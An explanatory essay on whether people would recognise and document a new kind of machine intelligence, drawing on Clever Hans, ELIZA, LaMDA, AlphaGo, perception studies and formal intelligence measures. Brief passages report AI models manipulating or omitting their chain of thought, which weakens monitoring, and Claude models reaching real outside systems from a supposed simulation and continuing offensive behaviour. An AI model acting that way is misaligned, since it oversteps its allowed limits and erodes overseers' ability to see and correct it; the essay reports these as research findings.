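# Would humans recognise a new form of machine intelligence, and could its appearance be documented?

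## What would count as a new form of machine intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) began as the name of a research project. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 described research on machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems and learn. People now speak of "an AI" or "several AIs", and *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that nothing in the original usage established a new kind of being. The best-known systems of the 2020s are language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. The rules by which these programs work form during training instead of being written by engineers, and researchers study them afterwards, largely by experiment. The results sometimes surprise them, which raises the question of whether anyone would notice if a machine came to think in a way unlike any human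 being, and whether records from the time would let others check.

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to achieve goals across varied situations. A thermostat has almost none because it only regulates temperature, while a person who can cook, settle a quarrel and find the way home has a good deal.

Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports on a workshop whose speakers defined intelligence differently. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", which excludes insect larvae that perform a task well without understanding its purpose. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, was more willing to call competence in a single narrow domain intelligent, so his definition might include a chess program that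 Dennett's would exclude. The definition offered by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, required an internal model of oneself and one's surroundings. The rough definition follows Dennett in requiring breadth, but it does not specify an internal structure, because a new form of intelligence might lack the one people have.

It also leaves out consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain or the look of a colour. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point to a broad consensus that many animals without sophisticated cognition, such as fish and reptiles, can be conscious. A language model can produce a moving account of its feelings, but training on human text would lead it to do so whether or not it had any. A machine could therefore be intelligent in a new way without being conscious, and evidence of one is not evidence of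 the other.

### Three departures from human thought

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that people mean when they call a machine mind alien. The mildest is a difference in ability, where a system does something no person has managed but people can still see exactly what it did. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture connected with Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians had not found the disproof themselves, but they recognised it as one when they checked and analysed the argument.

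A machine may also produce ideas that people were unlikely to form but can follow once shown. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such ideas. The researchers broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas, then trained one model to score how well a set of ideas fits together and another to score whether any community of authors is well placed to combine them. The "alien space" consists of combinations that fit together but that no such community is likely to propose. To test the system, they built it from pre-2025 data and used it to select less than 1% of the possible combinations. Combinations from 2025 papers appeared in that selection 35.9 times as often as expected by chance. The result was much weaker for combinations that the paper counts as strictly novel, which are the most relevant here. They appeared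 3.24 times as often as expected by chance, even when the selection gave extra weight to unlikely ideas.

Any test of this sort can confirm only ideas that people eventually reached. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), which describes an earlier algorithm with the same aim, acknowledges this limit and says that most of an ideal algorithm's predictions should go undiscovered in the years that follow. Among the few that scientists did discover, the average date of discovery was later at higher "alienness" settings.

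The strongest departure is an alien concept, one that a model uses and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where lifespans are falling and nobody can work out why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data until it finds the crucial factor. It can point to instances (some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds, a recent high-pressure system), but no word or phrase in human language describes what they have in common. The case is hypothetical, as are the examples of such concepts that Pierucci and colleagues give. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, had earlier made a similar distinction between a "cultural alien", which they had built and whose ideas are unfamiliar but understandable,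 and a "cognitive" one, which they only imagined and whose predictions no human scientist could understand or represent.

People may come to understand categories for which they now have no concept. Cappelen and Dever think that people could sometimes learn an alien category from enough examples, or coin a word for it and defer to the machine about what the word covers. If people did come to grasp it, it would turn out to have been an idea nobody had yet had. It is easy to establish that we lack a concept, but very hard to establish that we could never have it.

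Pierucci and colleagues also list goals that differ from what people intended but that people can still describe in ordinary words. A system could have such goals along with any of these departures or none of them.

### The dispute over "alien intelligence"

Millière and Buckner think that writers should not apply the phrase "alien intelligence" to language models, at least until someone says what it means, and call it "an almost complete dodge". People who use the phrase treat it as obvious that the models' linguistic behaviour is intelligent and claim that the processes behind it are not much like those in people, but the label provides no scientific method for assessing either claim. Millière and Buckner worry that a model may have memorised any particular answer, as a student might memorise a marking key. A standard based only on behaviour also cannot distinguish between two systems that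 give the same answers by quite different procedures. That objection also applies to the rough definition above if anyone uses it as a test instead of a starting point.

They object less to the phrase in the natural sciences. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have succeeded by finding features too complex for people to understand. Whether or not one calls that alien, scientists largely agree that its purpose is to predict and perhaps control natural phenomena, while no comparable standard exists for conversation.

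Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends the phrase. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he argues that machine intelligence comes from a process fundamentally different from the one that produced human intelligence, so nobody should assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. He adds that the two can't be compared directly, because a system can surpass people on some dimensions and not on others, and its overall capability becomes harder to judge as the list of dimensions grows. This is a good reason not to treat a model as a person with unusual talents, but it doesn't supply the methods of assessment that Millière and Buckner ask for. Evidence from reasoning tasks also supports their position. As language models improved, their performance and even their patterns of error on many of these tasks became more like people's, which the word "alien"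 would not lead anyone to expect.

The phrase seems most defensible when its users specify which departure they mean and how to measure it. Artiles and colleagues do this by defining "alien" through two scores that others can recompute. When people apply the phrase to a whole language model without specifying these things, it mostly conveys that they are impressed.

### Models, agents and the records they leave

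To decide whether a machine has done something new, we first need to know which machine we mean, because people use "the AI" to mean several things.

The lowest level is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them by repeating a simple step an enormous number of times, which is why Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. A company can run many copies of the same weights at once, and anyone who holds the checkpoint can run the model again later.

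A language model alone only returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program supplies a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a next step. The program then carries out that step, such as a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the result back as text, and the cycle repeats. Many agents also have a memory. In one design that Millière and Buckner describe, the program stores an agent's experiences as plain sentences, retrieves the relevant ones, and has the model draw general conclusions from them and turn these into plans. They add that the behaviour still goes back to a prompt that a human wrote, so "agent" here does not mean something with purposes of its own.

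The harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. Changing it can change what a system can do without changing the weights. For example, a code interpreter makes language models considerably better at hard mathematics problems. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* argues that a model, a store of retrieved documents, a scheduler and a set of tools may jointly produce what looks like one speaker, and that it is unclear what "it" refers to when the same conversation runs across several copies and restored checkpoints. Someone who claims to have found a new intelligence therefore has to say whether it belongs to the weights, to the weights in a particular harness, or to several agents together.

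A log is any record generated while an AI system runs. A transcript is the log of one agent's run. It contains the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs, but not the computation that turned the inputs into the outputs. Interpretability research tries to explain that computation, and an investigator who attempts this after the run will need the model's weights as well as the transcript.

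The written reasoning in a transcript, called the chain of thought, is text that a model produces before it answers or acts. It is unusually informative, and OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish its content during training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AIs, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

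### Emergence, alone and in groups

An emergent ability is a skill that seems absent in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones. Millière and Buckner cite results suggesting that some sudden gains appear only at extremes of scale and computing power. If so, researchers cannot count on learning what the largest models will do by studying small open ones.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of an AI system, or of several together, that its developers neither designed nor predicted. It can be foolish or clever, so it is a reason to look more closely but not in itself a sign of intelligence. An episode is a period of emergent behaviour, with a beginning and an end, that someone may later want to study.

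A naming game shows how a group can do something that none of its members does alone. In such a game, a hundred agents might meet in pairs, with every pair naming the same object. At first they choose more or less at random. But each agent's choice becomes part of the text its partner works from, which makes the partner slightly more likely to use that name next time. One name gains a small lead by luck, more agents encounter it, and the lead grows until everybody uses it. Pierucci and colleagues describe research in which populations of language models reached consensus this way with no shared preference at the start. The convention belongs to the population, since one agent cannot have a convention by itself. Any single agent's transcript would show a few unremarkable exchanges about a name, so an investigator would have to read many side by side to see what had happened.

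The same ingredients can produce richer behaviour. In Smallville, a simulated town with 25 agents, the agents spread news, formed relationships and organised a Valentine's Day party, starting with only their initial prompts. Pierucci and colleagues treat two incidents in 2026 as evidence of how large such coordination can become in practice.

### What recognition involves

People can fail to see an intelligence that is there (a missed case) or see one that is not (a false alarm). Millière and Buckner observe that the distinction between performance and competence "cuts both ways". A system may perform well because it has memorised text, without any general ability, or perform badly because of some incidental limit, just as a tired speaker can make a grammatical slip in a language she knows. Vocabulary can also sway people's judgement before anyone runs a test. Millhouse and colleagues record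 Mitchell's warning that researchers who describe a program as "reading" easily come to believe that it does what human readers do.

Either mistake can occur at any of four steps. People have to notice an anomaly, keep a record of it, classify it correctly and persuade others. Noticing requires someone who is looking and who has an expectation that the behaviour violates. The order is not strict, because a computer can store logs for months before anyone notices something odd in them. Investigators can therefore make up for noticing an anomaly late, provided the logs have not been deleted.

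Without records, the later steps depend on anecdotes. Early comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, relied heavily on them. According to Millière and Buckner, this led researchers into dead ends and caused them to over-interpret what may have been flukes. They fear the same could happen with AI, because many of the most striking results concern company systems that outsiders cannot examine or reproduce.

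Good records do not guarantee a correct classification. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models, which had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, reached real outside systems through a configuration error. One model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the environment was simulated, yet the offensive behaviour did not reliably stop when investigators made it clearer that the environment was real. People had noticed the anomaly and had the transcripts, but Anthropic still revised its earlier interpretation, as Pierucci and colleagues recount, and cautioned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its chain of thought alone.

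The search for extraterrestrial life has a similar difficulty. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) examines the strategy of establishing that aliens exist by eliminating every other explanation. This strategy is prone to false alarms because a sufficiently broad alien hypothesis can fit any data, while the ordinary explanations will occasionally fail by chance. The hypothesis that a new intelligence is responsible can fit any data just as easily. To be of much use, it would have to predict something that a bug, a memorised passage or an instruction in the harness would not produce.

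Persuading others depends on trust. Among scientists, according to Duede and Evans, direct justification for accepting a colleague's result requires understanding the methods, and indirect justification requires knowing something about the colleague's reputation or the origin of the data. Shared methods and data supply both kinds of justification, but they also make confirmations less independent, so a field can grow more certain of a finding while the finding becomes less likely to hold up elsewhere. Agreement among people who use the same tools on the same company's models would therefore be weak evidence, whether they agreed that a new intelligence had appeared or that none had.

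## How well have people recognised unfamiliar minds before?

People have long judged unfamiliar minds, first in animals and, since the 1960s, in computer programs. They have credited some with abilities they lacked and overlooked real abilities in others. We know more about how the first kind of error happened, largely because of one investigation of a horse called Clever Hans.

### False alarms

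In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to read, do arithmetic, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. In September 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf watched the horse and saw no signals. It declared only that von Osten was not using tricks, but many people took this to mean the commission believed the horse could reason.

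Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then ran paired trials in which the questioner knew the answer in only one trial of each pair. *Clever Hans* describes his addition test, in which von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each test knowing the sum, Hans got 29 of 31 right. With written numerals, he was right 98% of the time when the questioner could see the number and 8% of the time when nobody present could.

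The answers were therefore coming from the people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually saw the cue by watching von Osten closely. Questioners unintentionally bent forward very slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the right number came, which stopped it. Once Pfungst knew the movements, he could get any answer from Hans by making them deliberately, without asking a question. He also made them involuntarily whenever he concentrated on a number.

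Von Osten had done experiments too, and they had misled him. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, it was unclear in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans could see past the edge. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans could not see, and because 72% of the answers in them were right, the horse appeared not to need to see anyone. Von Osten also believed that Hans could hear questions that people only thought, and when he blocked the supposed sound, 95% of the answers were wrong. Pfungst could not reproduce this result and attributed it to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected the horse to fail, which presumably affected how he moved his head.

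People looking for arithmetic in Hans raised a false alarm and missed a real ability. Hans had learned, for carrots and bread, to read movements so slight that practised human observers overlooked them. Stumpf called the precision of this perception "astounding in the highest degree", but he then went too far the other way by generalising from one horse. He took the failure of von Osten's four years of lessons as support for the old view that animals, up to and including hoofed ones, cannot think in concepts.

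The same thing happened in the 1960s with ELIZA, a computer program that imitated a psychotherapist, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword and turned the user's own words into a question, so someone who typed that they were unhappy might be asked how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase. By Weizenbaum's account, many users became convinced that the program understood them, even when they had heard how limited it was. Like Hans, ELIZA got its material from the person interacting with it. But the evidence about its users is much weaker than Pfungst's because it consists mostly of anecdotes.

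In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's conversational language model LaMDA was sentient. His main evidence was a transcript he had edited together from several sessions that he and a collaborator held with the model. LaMDA's replies described feelings and a fear of being switched off. But Lemoine had told the model that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and had asked whether that was true. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, and later dismissed him.

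Lemoine's claim was about consciousness, not intelligence, and his method was weak. When Nitasha Tiku, who reported the story for *The Washington Post*, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that the model had told her what she wanted to hear, but that explanation fits his own transcript equally well. Pfungst had hidden the answer from the questioner to find out what the horse could do without the questioner's help. Lemoine had no such control, and it is hard to see how to design one for a question about feelings, but he could at least have run matching sessions in which his questions assumed that LaMDA was not conscious.

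### Missed cases

Shortly before the First World War the eye specialist Carl von Hess argued that bees were colour-blind. Bees in the dark moved towards whichever coloured light was brightest, as a colour-blind animal would. Karl von Frisch, a young zoologist, suspected that bees looking for food might behave differently. He fed them on a blue card that lay among grey cards of many shades. When he took the food away, they still flew to the blue card, which they could not have picked out by brightness alone. Von Hess's observations were sound, but he had tested bees in a situation where they do not use colour and concluded that they could not see it.

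Seeing colour requires little intelligence, but the same pattern appears with memory. Many psychologists believed that only humans remember particular past events, as opposed to facts and habits. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested this with scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. The jays hid worms, which they preferred, and peanuts. Worms rot, and jays that had learned this looked for worms after four hours but for peanuts after five days. The researchers had removed the food before each search, so the birds could not have found it by smell. To search this way, a jay needs to know what it hid, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" memory because their experiment could not show whether a jay relives the event. The experiment persuaded many researchers that memory for events was worth looking for in animals.

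Both experiments succeeded because someone had worked out what the animal does to survive and designed the problem around that behaviour. A memory test that required a spoken answer would have excluded the jays. Nobody knows what the equivalent of foraging would be for a language model. People train it to answer questions, but an unfamiliar ability might appear in some other activity.

Experts have also misjudged a machine. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge than convention recommended at that stage. The English-language commentators found the move very strange, and one said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. David Silver, who led the research, later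 reported that the program had calculated the chance of a human playing it as about one in ten thousand.

Observers corrected this misjudgement within hours. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and anyone could replay the whole game from the record. When an AI agent behaves strangely while doing office work or searching the web, there will seldom be a final score to correct observers' first impression. If the behaviour looks like a mistake, they will probably treat it as one and move on.

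Once people had recognised AlphaGo's strength, some described it in terms that went well beyond the evidence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Silver as saying that AlphaGo only "thought it would win" towards the end of one match. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had proposed in 1976 that, to counter such misleading vocabulary, a programmer who has named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

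### Seeing what one expects

The commentators on AlphaGo saw exactly where the stone was, but their first thought was still a familiar one, that the move was a mistake. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), the psychologists Bruner and Postman showed something similar with playing cards. They painted some cards in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They then showed 28 students five cards each, including one to four wrongly coloured ones, using a device that displays pictures briefly. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

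Students needed to see a normal playing card for 28 milliseconds on average to recognise it, and a trick card, with its suit in the wrong colour, for 114. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards after a full second. Of the 28 students, 27 confidently reported at least one trick card as an ordinary one, such as calling a red six of spades the six of hearts. Half compromised on the colour of at least one red trick card, seeing it as purple, brown, or black in a red light. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

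Sixteen students became confused at some point, and one of them said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Others began to feel that something was wrong before they could say what. Six of them fixed on the real but minor clue that the symbols seemed upside down, and two of those six never worked out what was wrong with their cards.

Students recognised trick cards faster once they had experience with them. Those who met a trick card before they had seen any other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. Those who had already recognised one trick card needed 230, and those who had seen two or three needed 84. Practice with normal cards gave no such benefit, so the improvement probably did not come only from getting used to the device, although Bruner and Postman admit that their design could not fully separate the effect of familiarity with the device from that of experience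 with trick cards. If something similar holds for machine behaviour, people should recognise a second strange episode sooner than the first.

The experiment has become a standard illustration of how people resist anomalies, although there is rather little evidence for this. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The entry rates the outcome as mixed and quotes Horner and Tung's conclusion that their findings did not fit an interpretation of resistance to incongruities.

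Even if the original result is right, it may not tell us much about scientists. Brewer and Lambert (1993), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, reviewed the psychological evidence and concluded that expectations change what people literally see only when the image is weak or ambiguous. In their example, a ballpoint pen still looks like a pen after someone has told you it is a platypus. The historical cases they accept fit this limit. For decades after Galileo first turned a telescope on Saturn in 1610, astronomers drew the planet with small satellites or handles. In 1655 Christiaan Huygens realised that it might have a ring, and within a few years of his publishing the theory most astronomers saw one. In the early 1900s about a hundred scientists published almost 300 papers on "N rays", which do not exist. They had been looking for slight changes in the brightness of a spark.

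An AI system's log is legible text that investigators can reread as often as they like, whereas people in the card experiment glimpsed a card for a thirtieth of a second. The experiment is therefore at best an analogy for what might go wrong when investigators read logs. Brewer and Lambert argue that expectations matter more in other parts of scientific thinking than in perception. Expectations affect what people attend to, how they interpret it and how they remember it. People tend to misremember details that did not fit their expectations as ones that did. An engineer who recalls an odd run a month later may remember it as more ordinary than it was.

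In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a hypothesis affects what people notice in data. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a waving gorilla. Some students received three hypotheses to test, while others were asked only what they concluded from the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were almost five times higher for the students without hypotheses, though only 33 students took part. *The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that an irrelevant gorilla is a poor stand-in for a scientific insight, and that we would not blame a meteorologist for missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. This objection is fair as a point about how best to do ordinary science. It has less force for emergent behaviour, which developers did not predict and which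 may therefore be unrelated to the question they are asking.

Expertise does not reliably help people notice the unexpected. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare prints, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. When it spread across nearly the whole print, 9 of 20 novices noticed it but only 2 of 20 analysts did, although the analysts looked for longer and were much better at matching prints. This difference is not statistically significant if people who mentioned the gorilla only when questioned afterwards are excluded. When the gorilla was small and near the edge, the two groups did about equally well. In an earlier study that Robson and Tangen describe, 4 of 24 radiologists and no novices noticed a gorilla in a set of lung scans, but the researchers had put it near the kind of feature that radiologists look for.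 Experts seem to be good at noticing oddities where their training directs them to look, and to learn to ignore variation that does not usually matter.

### Morgan's canon and "anthropodenial"

Psychologists had a rule against false alarms before Hans became known. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan, who studied animal behaviour in Britain, advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, fits the case of Hans well, because attention to small movements requires less than arithmetic and accounts for the results. But an animal may use a higher process even where a lower one would have been enough. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out the higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

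The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists were so afraid of treating animals as human that they made the opposite mistake of denying humanlike traits in them, which he called "anthropodenial". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI, suggesting that people may dismiss a model's ability because it does not work in a recognisably human way, or hold models to standards that humans would not meet either.

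De Waal reasonably argued that when closely related species, such as humans and other apes, behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that evolution produced the same behaviour twice through different mechanisms. This argument doesn't apply to language models. They share no ancestor with us, and they sound human because they learned from human writing, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

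Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to machines, because it relies on a scale from lower to higher processes that Morgan devised for animals. Vast memorisation may be the simplest explanation of a model's correct answers, though it would be a far-fetched explanation of a person's. Anyone who applies the canon to machines has to decide what counts as simple for a machine, which is a large part of what they wanted to find out.

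### Competence that a test can hide

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue for investigating each capacity empirically. They start from the distinction between performance and competence, which the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 should govern comparisons between people and machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study models rarely consider that a model may perform poorly despite being competent, though psychologists routinely consider this with human subjects.

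They describe two biases. One is to assume that whenever a model fails a test, it lacks the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than anyone had tried with people.

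Test results also depend on how the tester puts the question. A tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires them to judge grammar explicitly. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write out their reasoning. A model can have a general method for solving a problem and still get answers wrong because memorised answers interfere with it.

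A determined enthusiast could excuse any failure by blaming an extra demand of the test. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by requiring that the extra demand really does make performance worse and that it is separate from the ability being tested. It can be hard to settle whether the demand is separate. Language models can solve puzzles such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE, but they do worse when the tester shuffles the alphabet. Some researchers conclude that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others reply that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which it does badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them.

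The second bias is what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people cannot have solved it in a general way. Whether a model can add, for example, depends on how well its method generalises. A model that has learned a method that works for any numbers can add, even if no person uses that method. A model that had only stored a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Mechanistic chauvinism bears most directly on new forms of intelligence, since someone who holds this bias will discount a machine because it thinks in an unfamiliar way.

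People also tend to judge other minds against an inflated picture of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the mistakes people make.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers must begin with human abilities, because those are the ones they know, but they want to use them as a template for the search and not as a condition for success. This would help people to recognise a familiar ability that works in an unfamiliar way. It offers less help with an ability that has no human counterpart, because nobody would have put it on the list of things to look for. (Whether existing systems are already generally intelligent is a separate dispute.)

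### Passing for human

The best-known test of machine intelligence uses human behaviour as its only standard. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then choose the one they thought was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They chose Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

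A test in Finnish had a similar outcome, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games and wrong in 16, with the judges undecided in the other three.

Turing test results depend heavily on the rules. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's own guidelines as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They consider claims that language models have passed the test premature. The experiments also differed in their models and the instructions given to them, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the stricter rules.

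Who is right hardly matters for recognising an unfamiliar intelligence, however, because the judge's task is to find the human being. Anything strange about a participant counts against it, whether it comes from stupidity or from a kind of thought the judge has never encountered. A machine that thought in a new way could pass only by hiding this, so the judge would learn nothing about the new way of thinking.

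Jones and Bergen's baselines show that the test can be a poor measure of ability. Participants took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a language model that could write working computer programs, 21% of the time.

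## Could tests show that a new kind of intelligence had appeared?

Some researchers have tried to avoid the Turing test's reliance on human behaviour by defining intelligence mathematically and deriving tests from the definition. Two such definitions differ on whether human abilities should be the standard.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to the rough definition used so far. In its model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair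 coins, the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

Their formula adds up how well an agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
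- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It is small for an environment with a simple pattern and large for a complicated one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times less than one that takes 10.

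There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Without that appeal, it is hard to see why these weights would be better than others.

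The formula gives higher scores to agents that can handle a wider range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. The score doesn't depend on how an agent works inside or how much computing power it needs. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent.

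This looks promising for recognising an unfamiliar intelligence, since nothing in the formula refers to human beings. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do much better than some learning programs. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they have no complete solution. Instead of calculating the score, they suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and they describe the task as not straightforward.

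The weighting could also hide a new kind of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted Deep Blue to score low, but a system with a remarkable new talent for some very complicated environment would score just as low if it failed in simple ones.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring performance alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he points out that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the system may still be unable to cope with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, its score on a task is

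skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over many tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Priors are how much of the solution the system already contained when it started, and experience is how much relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to depart from what would have been enough during training. If the simplest program that worked in training still works in the final test, the difficulty is zero and so is the score. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task but one needs a third as much in priors and experience combined, it counts as three times as intelligent there.

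Chollet used his definition to design a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets three attempts, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles require no language, only basic ideas about objects, numbers, space and goals, which people are born with according to one theory in developmental psychology.

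Chollet himself notes that his formula leaves out several kinds of efficiency, such as efficiency in computing power, time and energy. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that organisms invent their own tasks and keep themselves alive, while a system can learn a fixed benchmark without doing either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

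However, Chollet proposes giving no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human experience, which is the most important omission when looking for a new kind of intelligence. He accepts that a very different intelligence could exist and be worth having, but thinks we can currently make meaningful assessments only of tasks relevant to people. His measure could therefore identify a machine that learns human tasks in an unfamiliar way, but it would not count a machine's quick learning at something no person does.

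### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale can measure intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but the possible goals and environments vary enormously, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weight them. One reasonable scheme might rate a system at 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give a very different figure.

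Suppose that system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, while system B scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, both systems average 60. If mathematics makes up 60% of the total, A leads by 66 to 60, but if planning makes up 60%, B leads by 60 to 54. Which system ranks as more intelligent therefore depends on how the testers choose to weight the subjects.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. They expect AI to be "strange" because its design, history and surroundings are so unlike ours. A strange intelligence may far surpass people at some things and fall well short at others. It may even combine, within one subject, unusual insight with errors few people would make.

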